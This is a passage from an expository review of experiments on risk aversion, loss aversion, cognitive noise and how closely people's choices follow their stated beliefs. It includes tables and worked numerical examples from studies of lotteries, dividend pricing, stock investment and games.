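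Confusion could produce the same pattern as a distaste for risk. Suppose someone values gambles by picking amounts at random between $0 and $25. Her average answer will be $12.50, which is five times the expected value of a 10% chance of $25 and a little over half that of a 90% chance. She will appear to love long shots and to be cautious about near-certainties, though she never considered the odds. Cognitive noise, which Oprea and Woodford (2026) review in *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise*, could have a similar effect on people who do try to weigh the odds.

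Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, responds that the comprehension questions were meant to teach the task, and that participants made fewer errors as they went along. Among participants who made no errors on these questions, the average valuation of the mirrors was still off in the usual direction, and about three quarters of the wrong valuations leaned that way. The correlation between lotteries and mirrors was also about as strong in this group.

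This reply shows that the median hides many mistakes, but it doesn't rule out carelessness. When the right answer is $2.50 on a scale that runs to $25, careless errors have much more room above it than below, so most will be too high, which is the usual direction. Someone who is careless with mirrors will probably also be careless with lotteries, which would explain the correlation. But if carelessness affects lotteries too, some of the risk attitudes that economists have measured with price lists are errors, which is part of what Oprea claims.

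#### The 2026 experiments

In the US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) gave people simple choices instead of asking them for values. For example, a participant chose between an 80% chance of $30 and a sure $23 or $25. The sure amount was $1 above the gamble's expected value about half of the time and $1 below it otherwise, so a risk-neutral person would take it in about half of the choices. In the riskless version, a certain payment of 80% × $30 replaced the gamble. Here, an unbiased person would also pick the amount that required no calculation about half of the time.

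Their first experiment, with 999 people, initially seemed to support Oprea. People chose the plain amount too often whether or not there was any risk. The researchers then tried to make it clear to people when there was no risk. In one version, participants had to write down the chance and payment for every color of ticket in a bag before choosing. In others, they saw a highlighted reminder that the task involved no risk. The researchers also ran an experiment with 1,200 people that presented the tasks much as Oprea had. The table shows how often people took the plain amount.

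| Version | With risk | Without risk |
|---|---|---|
| People chose first and described the options afterwards | 76% | 64% |
| People described the options before each choice | 74% | 55% |
| Reminder that there was no risk | 77% | 56% |
| Presentation similar to Oprea's | 78% | 60% |
| The same, with a reminder | 76% | 53% |
| The same, only people with no comprehension errors | 81% | 49% |

The preference for safety mostly disappeared in the riskless tasks once people understood them, but it hardly changed in the risky tasks. When the researchers made the lack of risk clear, the preference for the plain amount was at most about a fifth as strong in the riskless tasks as in the risky ones. In the version with descriptions before each choice, participants wrongly described 12% of the riskless tasks as risky. They took the plain amount in 71% of those cases, compared with 53% when they hadn't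 made this mistake. Some people were therefore applying their dislike of risk to tasks they wrongly thought were risky.

These results are a serious problem for the claim that risk aversion comes mostly from bad arithmetic. People who described the risky options correctly played safe more often than those who didn't (75% against 67%). If misunderstanding caused the caution, we would expect the opposite. The experiments show only that mistakes in the riskless tasks are poor evidence of mistakes in the risky ones, not that playing safe was good for the participants.

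The declining value of each extra dollar also can't easily explain this much caution. Matthew Rabin has shown that if this were the only reason someone turned down an equal chance of winning $11 or losing $10, she would also have to turn down an equal chance of winning a billion dollars or losing $100, which hardly anyone would do. The square-root utility in the scoring-rule example therefore has to apply to the money at stake in the experiment, not to everything a person owns.

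People might instead avoid gambles because they find them hard to evaluate. *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”* (Enke and Graeber, 2026) uses data on 948 choices between a sure amount and a gamble, each of which people faced five times. More people changed their answer at least once when the gamble's payoffs were more spread out (a correlation of 0.53). In Enke and Graeber's own survey, some people were unsure of their choice mainly because they couldn't know what they would get. Enke and Graeber asked these people what they meant by this, and about three quarters said that the risk made it hard to know which option was best for them. Such a person may take the sure amount because she knows what it is worth to her. This is not quite the same as disliking risk, and it isn't simply a mistake either. Enke and Graeber say that whether caution over small sums is a mistake remains contested.

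### When people are loss averse

Loss aversion helped move the typical 1992 participant's choice from the middling player to the safe one. But how strongly people dislike losses depends on how an experimenter describes the bet, as Ert and Erev (2013) show in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*. They offered students in Israel an equal chance of winning or losing 10 shekels (about $2.70), and described the amount to half of them as 1,000 agoras, which is the same sum. Each student decided whether to play the bet in one problem, and chose between the bet and a certain payment of zero in another. One problem from the session counted for real money. The table shows how many took the bet.

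| | Do you want to play? | Choose between zero and the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 agoras | 32% | 49% |
| 10 shekels | 53% | 52% |

A loss-averse person should refuse the bet in all four cases, but most students did so clearly in only one. They had to see a large number and also think of refusing as leaving things as they were. Ert and Erev list four other conditions that make people look loss averse:

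- The stakes are high.
- The cautious option also offers the best chance of coming out ahead.
- The experiment includes some very attractive gambles, which make the others look poor by comparison.
- The experiment is long, gives no feedback and makes expected values hard to calculate.

The team-owner experiments met the second condition, because the safe player was the most likely to succeed. Both groups saw the same options, so any loss aversion caused by the list would have affected both. This fits the finding that people who judged and people who chose played safe about equally often. If researchers asked one group "Will you buy this player?" and let another pick from a list that included the current team, they might well find a difference in caution, but it would come from how the options were described.

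The conditions also make the correction used by Andersen and colleagues less reliable. If a student accepts a bet in shekels and refuses the same bet in agoras, she doesn't have one fixed degree of risk aversion that a researcher can measure in a lottery and then remove from a probability report. For the correction to work, the lottery and the probability task would have to closely match in the size of the numbers as well as in the prizes.

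### Counting caution as error

If accuracy is scored by expected value, the owner with a fortune of 20 loses points for buying the safe player, although that is her best option. Unpaid probability estimates carry no such penalty, so comparing the two tasks could make her look like an excellent judge of probability but a poor decision maker.

In data from Bernheim and colleagues, when participants correctly described both options in a risky task, they picked the one with the higher expected value only 58% of the time. When they correctly described both options in a riskless task, they picked the better one 97% of the time. Nearly all of them could tell which of two amounts was larger, so most of the "errors" in the risky tasks were probably caution. That caution cost them little, because the two options never differed by more than $1 in expected value.

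Paying the owner for her estimates with a quadratic scoring rule wouldn't make the comparison fair, because risk aversion would then reduce her accuracy in both tasks by unrelated amounts. She might report 74% for a player she thinks has an 80% chance, and an experimenter would record this as misreading the chart.

It would be better to reward choices with chances of winning a prize. In the team example, we can add 20 to every payoff to avoid negative numbers, then make each point worth a 1% chance of winning a fixed prize. The middling player gives a 48% chance (0.6 × 80%), the safe player 37% and doing nothing about 30%. Even a very cautious owner should buy the middling player, since she can only win the prize or not, so a low score would be a real error. But some participants won't understand the scheme, as when estimates are rewarded this way. The design also doesn't measure how cautious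 people are when they face the original gains and losses.

A simpler check is to include options that no attitude to risk could justify. Ert and Erev gave students a choice between 4 shekels for sure and an equal chance of 5 or 7, and excluded anyone who took the 4. In a team-owner experiment, the equivalent would be a player with a lower chance of success, a smaller gain and a larger loss than another player on the list. Someone who buys that player has made a mistake whatever her attitude to risk, as long as she cares only about the money. But this check detects only obvious errors, and someone could pass it every time while badly misjudging the trade-off between a safe player and a promising one.

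## How closely do choices follow people's own stated beliefs?

A choice can be consistent with a belief whether or not the belief is accurate. Suppose a team owner wrongly gives the middling player only a 30% chance of success and keeps her current team. Her choice is sensible given her belief, because at 30% the player is worth 4 to her and doing nothing is worth 9.9. If she correctly gives him a 60% chance and still does nothing, her choice doesn't follow from her belief, unless she has another reason for refusing, such as a fear of losses.

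Economists have closely studied whether people's choices match their beliefs, because most economic models assume that people act fully on what they believe. In experiments and surveys, the prices people offer, the sums they invest and the moves they make in games follow their stated beliefs only loosely. It is harder to tell whether this happens because people fail to use their beliefs or because the numbers they report don't accurately reflect those beliefs.

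### Pricing a dividend

In *Insensitive Investors*, Charles, Frydman and Kilic (2022) had 300 people follow an imaginary stock for 30 periods. In each period it paid one of five dividends between $60 and $150. The dividend averaged $120.50 in the good state and $101.50 in the bad state, and the state carried over to the next period 80% of the time. Participants knew all of this but couldn't see the state, so they had to infer it from past dividends.

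In eight of the periods, participants stated the probability of each possible dividend and, on the same screen, the most they would pay for the next one. The computer then drew a random price, and the participant bought the dividend at that price if it was no higher than her maximum. She had no reason to misstate her maximum, because she could miss a good deal by understating it or pay too much by overstating it. The researchers calculated her expected dividend from her probabilities and compared it with her stated maximum.

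In the experiment, when a person's expected dividend rose by 10%, her offer rose by only about 6% (a slope of 0.63, with both amounts in logarithms). Risk aversion doesn't explain the shortfall. Someone who dislikes risk and always offers 85% of the dividend she expects would still raise her offer by 10%. People who expected higher dividends also tended to think those dividends were less variable, so a cautious person's offer should have risen by more than 10%.

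The researchers then recruited 300 new people and gave each of them the probabilities that one person in the first group had stated, presented as the true odds. The new participants only had to name a price. A 10% rise in the expected dividend now raised offers by almost 9% (a slope of 0.88). When the researchers allowed for how variable people thought the dividend was, the slopes were 0.61 for the first group and 0.82 for the second.

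These slopes come from the 2022 working paper. The published version (2024) reaches the same general conclusion, that people's valuations respond far too little to their expectations, and reports that the link is stronger when expectations are closer to rational. In the working paper, the slope was 1.07 for the half of the first group with the more accurate expectations and 0.51 for the other half.

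### Leaning on a default

Charles and colleagues attribute the weak link to cognitive noise. In their model, a person has a true valuation of the dividend, which combines her expectation with her dislike of risk, but she can't work it out exactly. Her thinking produces a rough figure, p₀, which equals the true valuation plus a random error with variance σ²ₑ. She also has a default, p̄, the price that seems normal for this kind of asset before she thinks about the case in front of her. True valuations vary around the default with variance σ²ₚ. Because she knows that her figure is rough, she offers a weighted average of the two:

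$$\text{offer} = (1-x)\,\bar{p} + x\,p_0, \qquad x = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

The model uses logarithms of prices, but this example uses dollars to simplify the arithmetic. Suppose a risk-neutral person has a default of $100, true valuations have a standard deviation of $12 around it, and her errors have a standard deviation of $9. The variances are 144 and 81, so x is 144/(144 + 81), or 0.64. When she expects a dividend of $110, her average offer is 0.36 × 100 + 0.64 × 110 = $106.40. When she expects $120, it is $112.80, so a $10 rise in her expectation adds $6.40 to her average offer.

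If being told the odds halves the standard deviation of her errors to $4.50, x increases to 0.88 and the same $10 rise adds about $8.80. So halving the noise is enough to produce a difference like the one between the two experiments. But the researchers didn't measure anyone's default or noise directly, and other numbers in the same proportions would give the same weights.

Relying partly on a default can be sensible. This person's typical error would be $9 if she offered her rough figure, but it is $7.20 when she offers the weighted average of that figure and the default. Someone whose offers respond weakly to her beliefs may therefore be making good allowance for errors in her arithmetic.

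The weak response can still mislead anyone trying to work out her attitude to risk. Suppose she expects $120 in good times, when dividends are fairly steady, and $100 in bad times, when they vary more. She offers $112.80 in good times, for an expected return of 6.4%, and $100 in bad times, for an expected return of zero. She seems to accept a lower return for taking more risk, but she is indifferent to risk and only slow to move away from her default.

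In their first experiment, Charles and colleagues found that expected returns fell as perceived risk rose, even though the participants were risk averse on average. When the researchers held the expected dividend constant, returns rose with risk, as they should for risk-averse people. Returns also rose with risk in the second experiment, where people's offers followed their beliefs more closely. A researcher who infers preferences from beliefs and choices can therefore mistake risk-averse people for risk-seeking ones if she assumes that they act fully on their beliefs.

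### How sure people are of their own answers

Nobody can observe cognitive noise directly, but people often know when they are unsure. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, asked 500 people to value lotteries, such as a 25% chance of $20, and then asked how certain they were that their true valuation lay within 50 cents of their answer. Someone who says she is 70% certain has a cognitive uncertainty of 30%. She knows the odds of winning but is unsure what the lottery is worth to her.

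People were not fully certain about 83% of their valuations. When they valued the same lottery twice, their certainty ratings were similar (a correlation of 0.70), and the valuations they were less certain about changed more (0.27). The ratings are therefore informative, although participants weren't paid to rate their certainty accurately.

People who were less certain how to value a gamble responded less to the odds. A 10-point rise in the chance of winning raised the valuation by about 7% of the prize among people with no cognitive uncertainty, and by about 4% among those with a cognitive uncertainty of 50%. People with no cognitive uncertainty typically showed almost no distortion of probabilities, so the curve of decision weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated may come largely from people who are unsure of their valuations.

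This correlation could arise because some people are careless about everything, so Enke and Graeber also made the task harder for a randomly chosen group. For example, they described a 10% chance as a chance of (7 × 6/2 − 11)%. People in this group were less certain of their valuations, and their valuations responded less to the odds. *Behavioral Attenuation* (Enke, Graeber and colleagues, 2025) reports 30 later experiments on subjects from saving to taxes. In 93% of them, decisions responded significantly less to the relevant facts when people were less certain.

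The same thing happens to probability estimates. Enke and Graeber had 500 other people estimate the probability that a computer had drawn colored balls from one of two bags, and those who were less certain gave answers closer to 50%. This may help explain why the fantasy sports participants, who estimated poorly and chose fairly well, got different results from the people who priced dividends. In the fantasy sports experiment, the choice was easier to read off the charts than the probability, while in the dividend experiment, people had to take an extra step to get from probabilities to a price. If people shift whichever answer they find harder towards the middle, estimates will be more distorted in the fantasy sports experiment and prices in the dividend experiment. Nobody has tested this by varying the difficulty of each task separately.

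### Turning expected returns into investments

*On the Decision-Relevance of Subjective Beliefs* (Yang, 2023) uses cognitive uncertainty to study investment decisions. Yang asked 1,200 people in the United States what return they expected from the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the next year. They then divided $1,000 between an account that followed the index and a safe account that paid 2%. A year later, each person had a 10% chance of receiving one hundredth of the value of one of their investments, so about $10 was at stake.

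A person may be unsure how much to invest because she doesn't know what return to expect, or because she doesn't know how to act on that expectation. To isolate the second kind of doubt, Yang told participants the average and spread of a hypothetical set of returns, asked how they would divide the money, and asked how certain they were that the best amount lay within $20 of their answer. He then split participants at the median level of certainty.

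The table shows how many percentage points of their money people moved into the index for each extra point of expected return. It covers participants who saw a simple description of the accounts.

| | Everyone | Surer half | Less sure half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own expectation | 0.76 | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Expected return given by Yang | 1.81 | 2.39 | 1.15 |
| Change in own expectation after an expert forecast | 1.37 | 2.21 | 0.81 |

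For a benchmark, Yang uses the standard formula for dividing money between a safe asset and a risky one:

$$\text{share in stocks} = \frac{\text{expected return} - \text{safe return}}{\gamma \times \text{variance of returns}}$$

If γ, which measures risk aversion, is 8 (towards the cautious end of experimental estimates) and the standard deviation is 15%, each extra point of expected return should add about 5.5 points to the share in stocks. Even the surer half responded to their own expectations only about a fifth as strongly. The level of investment didn't fit the formula either. People who expected the index to return nothing put about 60% of their money in it on average, although the safe account paid 2%.

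However, a slope of 5.5 is too demanding for this task, because nobody could put less than 0% or more than 100% of the money in the index. Yang gave participants expected returns of −10%, −5%, 5%, 10% or 15%. The formula recommends a share of zero for the two negative returns, so someone who followed it exactly would have a slope of about 3. The surer half came fairly close to that when they knew the expected return, while the less sure half responded less than half as strongly as they should have. The formula recommends a stronger response for less cautious people, though, and few people have a strong reason to be cautious with $10.

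Risk aversion can't easily explain the difference between the less sure and surer halves, because it would reduce people's investment in stocks whatever return they expected. The less sure people invested less than the surer ones when they expected high returns, but more when they expected low returns, as they would if they were staying near some middling amount. The difference remained after Yang accounted for people's risk aversion and how variable they thought returns were.

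Yang also made the problem harder for 423 randomly chosen participants by describing each account as a mixture of funds, some of which moved two or three times as much as the index or in the opposite direction. The slope fell from 0.76 to 0.21. Yang intended the two versions to be economically identical, but the fund weights printed in the paper make the risky account move 1.5 times as much as the index. By the benchmark formula, that alone should lower the slope by about a third. It fell by nearly three quarters, so the harder description probably mattered too.

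People who don't know how to use a belief also have less reason to improve it. Yang offered participants either an expert forecast or an extra 20 cents. About 51% of those given the simple description chose the forecast, compared with 40% of those given the complicated one. People who are unsure how to act may therefore end up with less accurate beliefs, as well as acting less on the beliefs they have.

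### Real investors

The link between beliefs and choices is similarly weak among people investing their own savings. Yang describes a study by Giglio and colleagues (2021) that combined a survey of the investment company Vanguard's clients with records of their holdings. Investors who expected stocks to return one percentage point more held only 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio in stocks, even after the researchers corrected for errors in the survey answers. Other researchers found similarly weak links among German investors and in people's hypothetical investments in housing.

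Real investors may have good reasons not to act on a change of mind. Selling shares can trigger a tax bill, retirement plans often limit or automate people's choices, and an investor may check her portfolio only once or twice a year. Charles and colleagues mention that in the market crash of March 2020, investors became more pessimistic about the short term but adjusted their portfolios much less than standard models predict. Their choices didn't necessarily contradict their beliefs, since someone who will retire in 30 years may not care much about the next few months.

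Obstacles such as taxes and trading habits may weaken the link between beliefs and choices in real portfolios, but the link was still weak in experiments that removed them. In Yang's experiment, the slope for people's own expectations was 0.76, close to the slope for Vanguard clients, though the tasks are too different for the similarity to mean much.

Comparing optimistic investors with pessimistic ones has another drawback, because the two groups may also differ in wealth, age or caution. Some researchers have therefore given randomly chosen people information that changed their expectations. Yang reports that Beutel and Weber (2022) did this with Germans' expectations of the national stock index and found that each extra percentage point of expected return added 2.8 percentage points to the share people would hold in stocks in a hypothetical task. That is four times the figure for Vanguard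 clients, and it is compatible with standard theory if people are very risk averse, with a γ of about 8. The link between beliefs and investments is therefore sometimes much stronger when an experimenter changes people's beliefs than when she compares people who already disagree.

### Beliefs and moves in games

A player's best move in a game depends on what she expects her opponent to do. In the game Rutström and Wilcox used, for example, Up pays 19 against Left and Down pays 1 against Right. If a player thinks there is a 20% chance of Left, Up is worth 3.8 and Down 0.8, so Up is her best response to her own belief, even if the belief is wrong.

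Many players don't make the best response to their own stated beliefs. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, had people play 14 games with three possible moves and state how likely they thought each of the opponent's moves was. On average, players failed to make the best response in almost half of the games. Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, list the rates from this and six other experiments. The table groups those figures and Wolff and Folli's own by the number of moves available.

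| Moves available | Share of moves that were best responses | Share for someone who guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 57% to 89% | 50% |
| Three | 52% to 69% | 33% |
| Four | 56% to 68% | 25% |

The raw rates are hard to compare because a random guess is more likely to match a player's belief when there are fewer moves. If a player either follows her belief or guesses at random, a 75% rate with two moves implies that she follows her belief 50% of the time. A 68% rate with four moves implies 57%, and the 52% rate that Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found with three moves implies only 28%.

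Some of these players may have been very cautious and preferred a likely gain of 1 to an unlikely gain of 19, or generous and wanted their opponent to win. But Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker suggest that people think about the game differently in the two tasks. Players seem to pay more attention to what the opponent has to gain when they state beliefs than when they choose their own moves. Like the history students who bid for a start-up without considering its chances, they may have a reasonable belief but not use it when they choose.

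#### Beliefs that change from moment to moment

Wolff and Bauer (2018), in *Elusive Beliefs*, propose that people often don't have a single probability in mind. Someone betting on a football final may put her team's chances at 60%, then lower them when she remembers that a top scorer is injured. In this account, a person has a range of plausible probabilities, lands on one of them each time she thinks about the question, and acts or answers as if that number were her belief.

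Suppose a player must pick box A or box B and wants to pick a different box from her opponent. Each time she thinks about it, she has a 70% chance of concluding that the opponent will probably pick A and a 30% chance of concluding that the opponent will probably pick B. If she thinks about it once to choose a box and again to report her belief, her two conclusions will agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). She will look inconsistent even though she always follows her current belief. If she instead has a 95% chance of reaching one of the conclusions each time, the two will agree about 90% of the time.

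Wolff and Folli, who published a later version of this work, tested the idea with 55 people at the University of Konstanz. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw four labeled boxes and won €7 if she picked a different box than a randomly selected participant in an earlier experiment had. She then reported how likely each box was to have been the other person's pick. Her attitude to risk didn't matter, because she could only win €7 or nothing. She also needed no arithmetic, because the best response was the box she thought the other person was least likely to have picked. Even so, only about 68% of choices were best responses to the participants' reported beliefs.

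Before choosing, participants saw between 0 and 360 of the earlier choices. Those who saw more were no more consistent, contrary to what the researchers expected. Wolff and Folli's explanation is that information confirming a person's first impression makes her surer, while information contradicting it initially makes her less sure. When they separated the two cases, consistency rose with confirming information and fell with contradicting information, and the two effects canceled out on average.

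The researchers developed this explanation after seeing the results, so the first experiment is weak support for it. They then ran two more experiments to test it. In one, they asked people for their probabilities a second time after a seven-second pause, with no new information. People often gave different answers, in the situations where the model predicted they would.

Moment-to-moment changes could also explain why consistency varies so much between experiments. Wolff and Bauer compare the experiment by Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker with a similar one by Rey-Biel, in which 66% to 69% of moves were best responses. By their measure, participants' beliefs were about three times as spread out in Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's experiment, which had a lower rate of best responses. However, this measure compares different people, who can disagree even when each is sure of their own view.

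### Are the stated beliefs wrong?

The weak link could also be an illusion created by errors in the reports. Suppose that a person's expected dividend varies from period to period with a standard deviation of $10, and that she always offers exactly what she expects. When she spreads probabilities over five dividends, she makes random slips, so that the expectation researchers calculate from her answers is off by a typical $7.60. The slope that the researchers measure will be too low:

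$$\text{measured slope} = \text{true slope} \times \frac{\text{variance of real beliefs}}{\text{variance of real beliefs} + \text{variance of reporting errors}}$$

Her true slope is 1, but the measured slope is 100/(100 + 57.8), or 0.63, the same as in the first dividend experiment. The fraction has the same form as the weight x in the model of cognitive noise, but in that model the noise is in the person's valuation, while here it is in the researcher's data. A researcher can't tell from a low slope alone which kind of noise is responsible.

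Charles and colleagues argue that if reporting errors were the only cause, the slope wouldn't have changed when they gave the same beliefs to new people. Yang points out that it could have. In the first experiment, the reported probabilities were an imperfect record of what people believed. In the second, the researchers told people that these probabilities were the true odds, so they were exactly what people had to go on. Reporting errors would therefore weaken the link between the probabilities and people's choices only in the first experiment, which is what happened.

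Yang's objection seems right, which limits what the matched beliefs can show. Reporting errors could account for up to two thirds of the first group's shortfall, or about half after allowing for perceived risk. They could also explain why the link between beliefs and choices was weaker for people with less accurate expectations, since someone who enters probabilities wrongly will look both misinformed and inconsistent. But they can't explain why the second group's slope was still below 1, because those participants had no beliefs to report.

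Yang's experiment gives better evidence that reporting errors aren't the whole explanation. He asked for people's expectations twice, once as a percentage and once as the future value of a $100 investment, and used the two answers to correct for random slips. This raised the overall slope only from 0.76 to 0.86. The correction assumes the errors in the two answers are unrelated, which is false if, for example, someone gives the same round number both times.

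Two of his other results don't depend on that assumption. When he told people the expected return, they couldn't misreport it, yet the surer half still responded twice as strongly as the less sure half. The complicated description of the accounts also weakened the link, and it can't have changed how accurately people reported their expectations, because they stated them before seeing the description.

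Reporting errors don't seem to fully explain the mismatch between moves and stated beliefs in games either. In an earlier version of their paper, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker used a statistical model that allowed for random errors in both, and still rejected the idea that the same beliefs lay behind them.

If Wolff and Folli are right, though, a reporting error is hard to define. Someone who says 60% now and 45% seven seconds later may be accurately reporting what she thinks each time. If a researcher compares her stated belief with a choice she made a minute earlier, the two may not match even though she followed the belief she held when she chose.
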